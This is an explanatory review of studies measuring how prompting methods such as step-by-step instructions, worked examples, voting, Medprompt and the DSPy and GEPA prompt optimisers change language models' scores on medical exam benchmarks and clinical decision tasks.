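Examples had raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, and similar examples had raised it more than random ones. Both kinds lowered o1-preview's score, and the similar ones lowered it more, for a loss of about 28 questions. On the other question sets, the effect was mixed and mostly small. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model.

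The tailored prompt helped slightly, by about three questions on MedQA. It describes the exam and the subjects it covers, but it also instructs the model to "think deeply and thoroughly", so the gain may have little to do with the medical description. Another test supports this. One prompt described an emergency and demanded a fast answer, while the other told the model to take all the time it needed. The unhurried prompt led to more hidden reasoning and a higher score on four of the five benchmarks, including 95.1% against 94.3% on MedQA. Wording can therefore still change how much a reasoning model reasons, although the hurried prompt also scored well.

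Ensembling was the only technique that raised the score on every benchmark, and it was expensive. In October 2024 o1-preview cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o. One pass through MedQA cost roughly $100, and the ensembles cost several times that, with some reaching about $1,000 or more. For the extra money, the 15-run vote got about 14 more questions right. The single pass was both more accurate and cheaper than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, which cost about $200.

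### A step-by-step instruction that still helped

In *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the advice to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. They gave o1-preview and GPT-4 the same questions with a direct prompt and with a step-by-step one. Two of the question sets were new, built from quizzes in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Question set | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step | o1-preview, direct | o1-preview, step by step |
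|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.5% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| PubMedQA | 52.8% | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| MedMCQA | 69.7% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| *Lancet* quizzes | 76.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| *New England Journal* quizzes | 83.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The step-by-step instruction raised GPT-4's score by 5.5 points on average and o1-preview's by 3.2, so it still helped o1-preview. But o1-preview gained the most on MedMCQA, where its score without the instruction was suspiciously low. Nori and colleagues got 81.4% from the same model with their plain prompt, almost exactly what Xie and colleagues got after adding the instruction. The instruction may have recovered accuracy that the direct prompt had lost, unless the two teams happened to sample questions of different difficulty.

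On the *Lancet* quizzes, more elaborate methods did worse than the step-by-step prompt alone. Adding a vote over several answers to that prompt gave a slightly lower score, 84.5%. Adding Reflex, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, gave 61.0%, about 20 points below the direct prompt.

### Newer models on eye questions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five models on 300 multiple-choice ophthalmology questions from StatPearls, a question bank for doctors in training. They sampled about a tenth of the text-only questions at each of three difficulty levels. Each model answered every question three times under each of two prompts, in a new chat each time, which produced 9,000 answers.

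The neutral prompt asked the model to choose the single best answer and give its reasoning. The role prompt opened with "You are an ophthalmology expert with advanced knowledge", asked for one answer with an explanation, and added that the model "may not remain silent".

| Model | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 82.8% | −0.9 |
| o3 | 78.8% | 79.7% | +0.9 |
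| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 74.2% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 68.9% | −2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 69.0% | −0.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering has limited impact on closed-ended medical questions, but they mainly tested the effect of claiming expertise, since both prompts ask for reasoning and a single answer. The paper describes the role prompt as a "plan-and-solve" prompt, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to plan. The study is decent evidence that telling a model it is an eye specialist doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about examples, voting or step-by-step instructions.

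The test was also too small to detect a gain of a point or two. The statistical comparison counted 900 answers per prompt as though they came from 900 questions, when there were only 300. GPT-5 often answered differently when given the same prompt again. Its agreement across runs was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for o3. Zhang and colleagues do not report GPT-5's reasoning setting, which might explain both its inconsistency and why it scored no higher than GPT-4.

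### Built-in reasoning

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show how a model's own reasoning can make a prompt look useless. They tested questions on mathematics, logic and reading, but not medicine. The gain from chain-of-thought is the accuracy with a step-by-step prompt minus the accuracy of a direct answer. But many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt forbids it, so the supposedly direct answer may still include reasoning. The team therefore measured direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the software wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which leaves no room to reason.

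With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen4-Max, a flagship model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was tested on 398 competition mathematics questions. It still gave long replies 79% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone and by 16.0 points over forcing it to give only the answer. Reasoning helped the model substantially, but prompting for it added little because the model usually reasoned anyway.

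The same experiments suggest why examples can hurt. On school mathematics problems, adding five example questions with only their answers cut the share of long replies across 29 open models from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the forced method blocked reasoning with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. So the examples contained useful information, but they also led models to copy the short format and skip the reasoning. The examples in the o1-preview tests also seem to have shown only a letter answer after each question. It is unclear whether they shortened the model's reasoning, and hidden reasoning is probably harder for a prompt to suppress.

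Results on mathematics questions may overstate how much chain-of-thought helps on medical ones, because many medical exam questions depend as much on recalling facts as on working through steps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, chain-of-thought added a median of only 0.7 points.

In medicine, the best test of this explanation would be a task with plenty of room for improvement. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports one that requires drawing correct inferences from clinical information, on which average accuracy with a direct prompt was only about 20%. A step-by-step prompt did not improve the scores of two reasoning models, o3 (22.8% to 22.3%) and Gemini 2.5 (28.5% both times), while the small GPT-4o mini gained 7.8 points. This pattern seems to reflect built-in reasoning, since a ceiling can't explain the lack of gain at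 28.5%. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained 5 points, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gained nothing. With only 40 items, none of these differences is reliable.

The question will be harder to settle with the newest models. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so evaluators cannot compare the same model with and without reasoning by changing a setting.

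### Scores near the ceiling

A model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better prompt, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure here than points gained. Voting over five runs added 1.8 points to GPT-4's MedQA score and 0.7 to o1-preview's, but it removed similar shares of their remaining errors, 16% and 14%. Most of the apparent decline in the benefit of voting therefore comes from the higher starting score. That can't explain the change for examples in the prompt, which went from helping to hurting.

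Scores on the exam sets have barely changed since o1-preview. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets in September 2026, using the same prompt for all of them. The best MedQA score was 94.7%, level with a single plain call to o1-preview two years earlier. The best MedMCQA score, on a sample of 1,000 questions, was 83.8%, compared with o1-preview's headline score of 83.9%. The best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, while GPT-4 with Medprompt had reached 82.0% in 2023.

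Models have improved on harder questions. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, 4.8 points above GPT-4o. On the reasoning questions in MedXpertQA, a more difficult set, it beat GPT-4o by about 26 points.

Some of the missing points are probably unreachable because the answer keys are wrong. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison of twelve models, all twelve missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or open to another defensible answer, but no clinician checked these verdicts. Only 12 of the 107 questions come from MedQA, so questions that every model missed account for about one of the five points still missing there. PubMedQA has 42 such questions out of 500, so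 its ceiling is much lower.

The ceiling also depends on showing the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from the same questions and had a model grade the free-text answers, average accuracy, excluding PubMedQA, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored only about 66%. Open questions leave far more room for a better prompt to help, but Nananukul and Kejriwal used a single prompt throughout, so their results can't show whether one would.

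### Questions seen in training

If a model has memorized a question and its answer, a clever prompt won't do better than a plain one. This is a reasonable concern because the exam sets have been public for years.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorization by showing models only the four answer options and asking for the hidden question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. All the models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. This gap may not come from memorization, since a question about a well-known disease is easier both to guess from its options and to answer. Of 120 successful reconstructions inspected, none reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, and 107 could be deduced from the options and textbook knowledge. In another check, models had to complete a question from its first half, and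 telling them which dataset it came from made no difference to how closely they matched the real text. The models' accuracy on the questions they couldn't reconstruct was close to their overall accuracy.

Tests with newer questions point to a small effect at most. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), which uses Iranian residency exams from 2011 to 2024, accuracy held steady on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which were written after the training cutoff of most of the models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their training cutoff, but the largest drop was 3.99%. Some of the decline may be due to changes in medical knowledge since the cutoff.

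The Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024 is the most useful test because models answered unseen questions under different prompts. Nori and colleagues chose it because it took place after o1-preview's training data ended. They kept the 275 questions that had one correct answer and no images, and left them in Japanese. With one plain prompt, o1-preview scored 95.6%, far above the usual pass mark of about 80%, so its high scores don't depend on having seen the questions. Its gains from prompting were small, between 0.6 and 2.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out three months before the exam, rose from 87.3% with five examples to 92.7% with Medprompt.

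The gain from prompting therefore shrank on questions that neither model could have memorised, so contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. But the exam results don't show whether the gain shrank because o1-preview has built-in reasoning or because its score was already close to the maximum. At 95.6%, it had only about 12 wrong answers left to correct, and the most elaborate procedure corrected around seven of them.

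## The same benchmarks run under five prompting methods

The studies so far each tested a few models with their own prompts, so their gains are hard to compare. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six models on seven benchmarks under the same five prompting methods. The team works at Stanford, which maintains HELM, a testing framework with public leaderboards. HELM usually gives every model one fixed prompt, and the team wanted to know how much the leaderboards depend on that prompt.

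### Models, benchmarks and methods

Four of the models are closed: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 Mini. The other two are open: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which is about 18 times smaller than Llama. Only o3 Mini is a reasoning model. The newest of the six dates from August 2025, so the scores are well behind those of current models.

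Three of the benchmarks are not medical. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The four medical ones are MedCalc-Bench, HEAD-QA, Medbullets and MEDEC. MEDEC contains short clinical notes that are either correct or have exactly one medical error, and the model has to tell which, so random guessing would score about 50%. The team used up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, though MEDEC has only 597 test notes.

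The five methods were:

1. The HELM baseline is HELM's own instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning. For MedCalc-Bench it reads "Given a patient note and a clinical question, compute the requested medical value."
2. Zero-Shot Predict puts the same instruction into a wrapper, a standard layout with named fields for the input and the output.
3. Zero-Shot CoT adds a reasoning field, which the model has to fill in before it gives its answer. This is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.
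4. BFRS (bootstrap few-shot with random search) keeps the reasoning field and adds up to three solved examples that software selects.
5. MIPROv2 also adds solved examples, and has a language model rewrite the instruction.

Each model answered every question once under each method, at temperature 0, and HELM graded all the replies in the same way.

### How the two optimisers search for a prompt

Experts designed Medprompt by hand, while BFRS and MIPROv2 automate the trial and error. BFRS and MIPROv2 are part of DSPy, a programming framework in which a developer specifies the inputs and outputs of a model call and software assembles the prompt. *DSPy* (2023) aimed to replace hand-written prompts without losing quality. Programs tuned this way raised several models' accuracy on school mathematics problems from 4–20% to 49–88%. The rise was that large mostly because the starting prompts were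 poor.

A prompt optimiser has to generate candidate prompts, run them on questions with known answers and compare the scores. It can't try every prompt, because any text could be one, and it can't inspect a closed model to work out which words to change.

BFRS does this with examples only:

1. The software runs the step-by-step prompt on training questions.
2. It keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly, with their reasoning, as Medprompt does.
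3. It draws a random set of up to three stored examples and places them in the prompt.
4. It scores that prompt on validation questions, a separate part of the training data.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 16 sets and returns the prompt with the highest score.

Medprompt looks up new examples for every question, whereas BFRS puts the same ones in front of all of them.

MIPROv2 searches over instructions as well. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced the original version, which works like this:

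1. The software builds several sets of solved examples, as BFRS does.
2. A second model, the proposer, reads a summary of the dataset and some solved examples, and writes several candidate instructions.
3. The software pairs one instruction with one example set and scores the pair on a small random batch of questions.
4. A statistical model uses the scores so far to estimate which instructions and example sets work well, and the software picks the next pair accordingly.
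5. Every few rounds, the software scores the most promising pair on the full set of questions. At the end it returns the pair with the best full score.

The estimate in step 4 saves a lot of testing. Ten instructions and ten example sets would make 100 pairs to test, but the Stanford team allowed only 13 rounds. With the small model Llama 3 8B, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues beat simpler optimisers on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13 points. They found that good examples usually mattered more than good instructions, except on tasks with conditional rules that a few examples don't make clear.

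Neither optimiser saw the test questions in the Stanford experiments. Aali and colleagues print an instruction MIPROv2 wrote for MedCalc-Bench, which casts the model as a medical expert in a busy emergency room and warns that the patient's life may depend on its accuracy. On average, MIPROv2's prompts scored 0.3 points lower on that benchmark than the plain step-by-step prompt.

### Where the gain came from

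The scores below are averages over all seven benchmarks, each with a margin of error of a little over 3 points.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 57.2% | 47.8% | 60.5% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 65.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
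| Zero-Shot CoT | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 66.2% |
| BFRS | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 73.1% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 66.2% |
| Best method minus baseline (points) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 6.1 |

Scores rose by about 6 points on average, and nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning field, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. BFRS then added 0.3 points, and MIPROv2 added nothing. For o3 Mini, which reasons without being prompted to, the best method was the wrapper without a reasoning field, and the gain came almost entirely from GPQA and GSM8K. On the four medical benchmarks, the step-by-step prompt changed o3 Mini's average by 0.2 points.

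The baseline did not ask for reasoning, so the 6 points measure the effect of asking for it and are little evidence about expert prompt design. The optimisers show almost no gain over Zero-Shot CoT, which tells the model to "think step by step".

The optimised prompts were also much longer. Compared with the baseline, the step-by-step prompt added 164 tokens to each question, while BFRS added 1,741 and MIPROv2 added 1,816. These counts exclude the reasoning that the model writes in reply, and providers usually charge several times more for output tokens, so the step-by-step prompt costs more than the 164 tokens suggest. It is still cheaper than the optimised prompts, which elicit the same kind of reasoning and also include examples. The most expensive run of the search for optimised prompts cost under $10.

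The size of the gain depended heavily on the medical task. In this table, each cell shows the baseline score and then the best score among the other four methods:

| Model | MedCalc-Bench | MEDEC | HEAD-QA | Medbullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% → 35.3% | 62.8% → 62.5% | 91.2% → 92.2% | 64.9% → 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.8% → 26.3% | 59.6% → 60.8% | 88.0% → 89.5% | 63.0% → 70.8% |
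| GPT-4o | 18.8% → 27.0% | 58.0% → 59.8% | 90.6% → 91.1% | 71.1% → 73.4% |
| o3 Mini | 34.0% → 34.7% | 68.7% → 69.2% | 89.3% → 90.9% | 81.2% → 82.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% → 22.5% | 52.9% → 62.0% | 85.4% → 86.2% | 60.7% → 68.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7% → 22.7% | 52.1% → 56.6% | 76.7% → 82.5% | 41.9% → 52.6% |
| Average gain (points) | 10.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Scores rose most on MedCalc-Bench, which makes sense because a model that has to state a kidney function estimate immediately can't work through the arithmetic first. They rose least on HEAD-QA, where Claude's one-point gain amounts to ten questions and is well within the margin of error of 1.8 points either way. Aali and colleagues suggest that HEAD-QA scores were already close to the maximum, which fits the 5.8-point gain by Qwen3 4B, the model that started lowest. They attribute the small gains on MEDEC to missing medical knowledge,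 but later work on MEDEC casts doubt on that explanation.

To check that reasoning was responsible, the team removed it from the optimised prompts and left the instructions and examples unchanged. On MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4o averaged 19.9% over three prompts without reasoning and 26.8% over three with it. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it. The three prompts without reasoning include the baseline, where Qwen scored 4.7%, so its two optimised prompts must have averaged about 10.7%. The bare wrapper scored 11.5%, so without reasoning, the examples and rewritten instructions gave Qwen no improvement over the wrapper alone.

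A limit on reply length may have lowered the step-by-step scores. The team capped replies at under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which leaves little room for a calculation with several inputs. GPT-4o scored only 26.6% on MedCalc-Bench with the step-by-step prompt, while the older GPT-4 scored 37.9% in Khandekar and colleagues' tests. Without reasoning, the two models' scores were only 2 points apart. The prompts were also worded differently, so the cap is just one possible cause.

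### Why prompts with reasoning score alike

Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the three methods with reasoning ended up so close together. Call the question *x*, the prompt *p*, the written reasoning *t* and the answer *y*. They assume that once the model has written its reasoning, the prompt hardly affects the answer any more:

P(*y* | *x*, *t*, *p*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *t*)

A new prompt can then change the answer only by changing the reasoning, so the answer probabilities can shift no more than the reasoning probabilities do. Shift here means total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes.

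The second factor is the decision margin *m*, the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. If a new prompt shifts the answer probabilities by less than *m*/2, the most likely answer stays the same. For example, if a model gives chlamydia a probability of 70% and syphilis 20%, the margin is 50 points, so chlamydia remains the most likely answer if a new prompt shifts less than 25 points of probability. Rewording should matter less if reasoning makes models more confident, or if different prompts elicit much the same reasoning.

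The team measured neither the margins nor the shifts, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is correct, scores could still vary, because two prompts that both ask for reasoning may elicit quite different reasoning. That seems to have happened with Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 68.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with the MIPROv2 prompt.

### Prompts that lowered the score

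Llama's 56.5% was also 8.2 points below its baseline of 64.7%, so the optimised prompt did worse than no prompt engineering. MIPROv2 chooses the prompt that scores best on validation questions, but that score can be partly luck, and the same prompt can do badly on the test. The team ran each optimiser only once per model and benchmark, so it isn't clear whether another run would have found a better prompt.

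The wrapper, which put the same instruction in a new layout, lowered scores more often. GPT-4o's score on HEAD-QA fell from 90.6% to 86.4%, a net loss of 42 questions. Llama lost 3.7 points on the same benchmark, Claude lost 4.5 on MEDEC, and Gemini lost 6.7 on GSM8K. The wrapper scored below the baseline in 16 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, although many of these losses were small enough to be noise.

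Aali and colleagues don't explain these losses. A layout with a single output field may discourage the reasoning that models often write without being asked, much as bare examples did in the mathematics tests by Ariel and colleagues. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's score on HEAD-QA recovered to 90.7% once the wrapper had a reasoning field. The step-by-step prompt was the safest of the four alternatives, scoring below the baseline in only 5 of the 42 combinations and never by more than a point.

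### Did the ranking really change?

When each model gets the prompt that worked best for it, the ranking of the six models changes on every benchmark except HEAD-QA and Medbullets, or five of the seven. Aali and colleagues conclude that prompt choice can materially alter a leaderboard, but most of the swaps in rank are too small to trust.

On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points under the baseline (34.0% to 21.0%). With the best prompts, Claude led by 0.6 points (35.3% to 34.7%). That is six questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two models are tied. o3 Mini's baseline lead clearly disappeared, though, because it was 130 questions. Qwen3 4B also overtook Llama, by two questions.

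MEDEC is the other medical benchmark where the order changed. Llama rose from fifth to third, passing Gemini by 1.2 points and GPT-4o by 2.2, but each score has a margin of error of 4 points. None of the medical swaps therefore shows that the model now ahead is better. If the two scores in each pair are treated as independent, only one swap in the study has a clear leader both before and after. It occurred on GSM8K, where Gemini led Qwen3 4B by 84.0% to 80.2% under the baseline and Qwen led by 91.9% to 84.2% with the best prompts.

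Choosing the best of five prompts by their scores on the test questions also inflates the gains. Nori and colleagues used held-out questions to guard against this. When the best prompt is chosen separately for each model and benchmark, as in the rankings, the average gain is 6.7 points. Using the step-by-step prompt throughout gives a gain of 5.7 points, so the inflation is at most about one point. The headline figure of 6 points is less prone to this inflation because it uses one method per model across all seven benchmarks.

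This selection does not explain the changes in order, however. When all six models get the same step-by-step prompt, the order still changes on the same five benchmarks. The main cause is that the baseline doesn't ask for reasoning. Under the baseline, o3 Mini reasoned anyway while the other five models mostly answered straight away, and much of o3 Mini's lead on MedCalc-Bench came from that difference.

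The first version of the paper reported a smaller average gain of 4% and ranking changes on three of seven benchmarks. Both figures match the latest tables for the four closed models alone, whose gains average 4.3 points. Adding Llama and Qwen raised the average, since they gained 7.0 and 12.6 points. On the two additional benchmarks with a changed order, GPQA and MEDEC, Llama moved past closed models. Six models also have more chances to change order than four, since they form 15 pairs instead of 6.

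### GEPA and feedback on wrong answers

BFRS and MIPROv2 judge a prompt by its score, which shows that an answer was wrong but not why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that uses written feedback as well. It works in a loop:

1. The software runs the current prompt on a few training questions and records the model's reasoning and answers.
2. It attaches feedback to each answer, for instance the correct answer and an explanation of the mistake.
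3. A second model, the reflector, reads the prompt, the answers and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same few questions, the software tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.
5. The software picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from those that have the top score on at least one validation question, with better odds for prompts that are top on many.
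6. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Step 5 keeps a prompt that handles some unusual questions well even if its average score is low, because the reflector might build on it. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark with both models they used, and that its gains were more than twice as large as MIPROv2's. None of their six tasks was medical.

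The Stanford team tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro. It raised the scores of five of the six models above the baseline, including GPT-4o's from 62.2% to 73.2%, but lowered Llama's from 64.7% to 63.4%. The average gain was 4.4 points, compared with 7.0 for the plain step-by-step prompt.

Other results are mixed too. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA found nothing better than its starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", on questions that require combining facts from several passages. That prompt scored 50.2%, and MIPROv2's 60-word replacement scored 47.4%. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2% to 90.8% on 500 mathematics problems. Part of that gain came from telling the model to format its answers like the answer key, for example as exact values instead of decimals.

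MEDEC, where the Stanford team had found little to gain, provides the best evidence that an optimiser can help on a medical task. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, ran GEPA with feedback that included the wrong sentence and its correction. On the same 597 test notes, GPT-5's score rose from 72.0% to 81.6%, about level with the better of two doctors who took the test (81.3%). GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so a better prompt can still improve the score of a model with built-in reasoning.

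The optimised prompt seems to have helped mainly by making the models less likely to report an error. With the original prompt, Qwen3 32B, a larger relative of the model in the Stanford tests, wrongly flagged 76.2% of the correct notes. GEPA's prompts told the models to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B then raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors. For these models at least, the trouble on MEDEC came partly from an unclear instruction, not just from the missing knowledge that Aali and colleagues suspected.

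The winning prompt also contained medical facts. One of its rules is that painful urination in a sexually active patient, with no organisms visible under the microscope, suggests chlamydia. This rule nearly answers the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man. These MEDEC notes are altered MedQA cases, so a rule from the training notes might reveal the answers to some of the test notes. But GPT-5 gained even more on 328 hospital notes from the University of Washington, rising from 57.6% to 72.9%, and GEPA had not used any notes from there. Leaked answers therefore can't be the main explanation for the gains. Both doctors still did better than GPT-5 on the hospital notes, at 76.0% and 77.2%.

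Smaller models gained less consistently. On the two sets of notes combined, Qwen3 4B rose from 54.4% to 61.9%, while the 1.7B and 0.6B versions reached only about 51%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

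## Clinical tasks on which engineered prompts help, change nothing or hurt

Most of the results so far come from large exam sets. Clinicians and medical schools have also run many comparisons, usually with fewer questions but on tasks closer to what doctors or patients do. The results are mixed. The same kind of prompt raised one model's score by 25 points on one clinical decision and lowered another model's by 21 points on a different one.

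### Five decisions about the same patient

Both of those figures come from a test on the 36 case studies in the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B make up to five decisions on each patient: list the possible diagnoses, choose the essential immediate steps, choose the tests, name the final diagnosis and recommend treatment. Before each decision, the model saw the patient's history and examination and the correct answers to the earlier decisions.

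With plain prompts, all three models were nearly perfect at the final diagnosis, probably because the earlier answers and test results had already narrowed it down. They did worst at choosing tests. The researchers then tried two variants of Medprompt, one with three solved cases similar to the question and one with three random ones. Both variants used a vote over three shuffled runs.

| Model | Higher with Medprompt | Lower with Medprompt |
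|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choosing tests | The other four decisions (treatment fell from 71.0% to 50.2% with similar cases) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Choosing tests (46.5% to 71.5% with similar cases) | Possible diagnoses, sharply, with similar cases |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Every decision except treatment | Treatment |

Similar cases did not consistently beat random ones. The researchers suggest that a set reasoning structure helps a model on tasks where it has no good approach of its own and hinders it where it does. The table is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

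The losses are less certain than they look. Only 12 of the cases had a question on immediate steps and 21 had one on tests, and about 30% of the cases for each decision went into the store of solved examples. That leaves roughly 15 questions on tests and 22 on treatment. The stored cases were ones the model had already answered correctly, so the remaining cases were harder than average for that model. If the plain-prompt scores cover all the cases, Medprompt was tested on a harder set, which would exaggerate its losses and understate its gains.

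The gain in choosing tests may have come from models ordering more tests rather than reasoning better. Answers earned partial credit, so a model that named three of five correct options scored 60%, apparently with no penalty for extra choices. Solved cases show a model how many tests the answer key tends to list, which could lead it to order more.

### Exam questions on which wording changed little

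In *Evaluating prompt engineering on GPT-3.5's performance in USMLE-style medical calculations* (2024), Patel, Raut and colleagues compared three prompts in July 2023. One told GPT-3.5 to answer the question, another told it to reason step by step before answering, and the longest told it to break the problem down, devise a strategy and check each step. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 of the questions, half of them calculations, and the rest were official sample questions for Step 1 of the American medical licensing exam.

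| Question set | Direct | Step by step | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 calculations written by GPT-4 | 79.4% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| 500 clinical questions written by GPT-4 | 54.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| 95 official sample questions | 61.7% | 62.8% | 57.4% |

The longest prompt scored lowest on all three sets, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The counts printed for the official questions (54, 59 and 58 correct out of 95) don't match these percentages. The percentages fit 58, 59 and 54 correct out of 94, so the first and last counts were probably swapped.

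Khandekar and colleagues raised GPT-4's score on MedCalc-Bench from 20.8% to 37.9% by asking it to show its working instead of giving the answer alone. Patel and colleagues did not find a similar gain on calculations, but their direct prompt did not forbid working and allowed replies of up to 700 tokens, so GPT-3.5 may have worked through the sums under all three prompts. Their answer key was also unreliable, which makes a real difference between prompts harder to see. Two emergency physicians checked the first 50 generated questions, and each agreed with GPT-4's answer on only 76% of them.

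In *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese*, Abrantes (2025) tested five prompts on 148 five-option questions from Portugal's 2023 exam for entry to specialist training. The questions were in Portuguese and the instructions were in English.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Correct | Llama 3.1 405B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 86.5% | 128 | 78.4% | 116 |
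| Brief instruction | 88.5% | 131 | 79.7% | 118 |
| Long instruction | 87.2% | 129 | 79.1% | 117 |
| Step by step | 89.2% | 132 | 78.4% | 116 |
| Prompt written by the model itself | 83.1% | 123 | 71.6% | 106 |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o answered four more questions correctly and Llama's score did not change. The only sizeable changes are losses. In the last row, the model wrote a new prompt for each question and then answered the question. Unlike MIPROv2, this method did not test the new prompts and drop the bad ones, which may be why both models did worse.

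Even Llama's ten-question loss is uncertain. The article describes it as significant, but the test comparing that prompt with the bare question gave a p-value of 0.89, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. An overall test across the five prompts found a difference for each model. It is reasonable to suspect that self-written prompts hurt, but these data don't show that any of the other four prompts is better than the rest.

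The step-by-step prompt also changed how often Llama chose each answer letter, although its score stayed the same. With the bare question, the letters it chose were distributed much like the correct ones (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the step-by-step prompt, the correlation was only 0.36. Each correlation is based on just five letters, but the drop suggests that the prompt changed Llama's answers without improving them on balance.

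### Gains that faded with stronger models

*Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* (2025) compares five OpenAI models on a midterm and a final exam, each with 100 questions, from a Taiwanese medical school. The questions included multiple choice, short answers, case analyses and images. The engineered prompt was two sentences that gave the model the role of an expert in medical teaching and asked for a concise answer with step-by-step justification. Each model answered each exam five times under each condition, and two reviewers marked the replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

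| Model | Midterm, plain | Midterm, with prompt | Final, plain | Final, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 69.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

The prompt helped GPT-3.5 most, helped GPT-4 a little and did almost nothing for the rest. That pattern matches the shrinking gains on exam sets, but the individual figures are unreliable. The article gives GPT-4o's midterm score with a plain prompt as 88.6%, 91.3% and 91.75% in different places. One table shows o1-mini gaining 3.1 points on the final instead of 0.2. The article also reports a score of 55.2% for GPT-3.5 on the image questions without explaining how a text-only model could process the images.

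The marking may also have favoured the engineered prompt, which asked for justification, because case analyses earned points for diagnosis, management and justification. A model that gave the right diagnosis but didn't explain it under the plain prompt would lose marks, then recover them under the engineered one.

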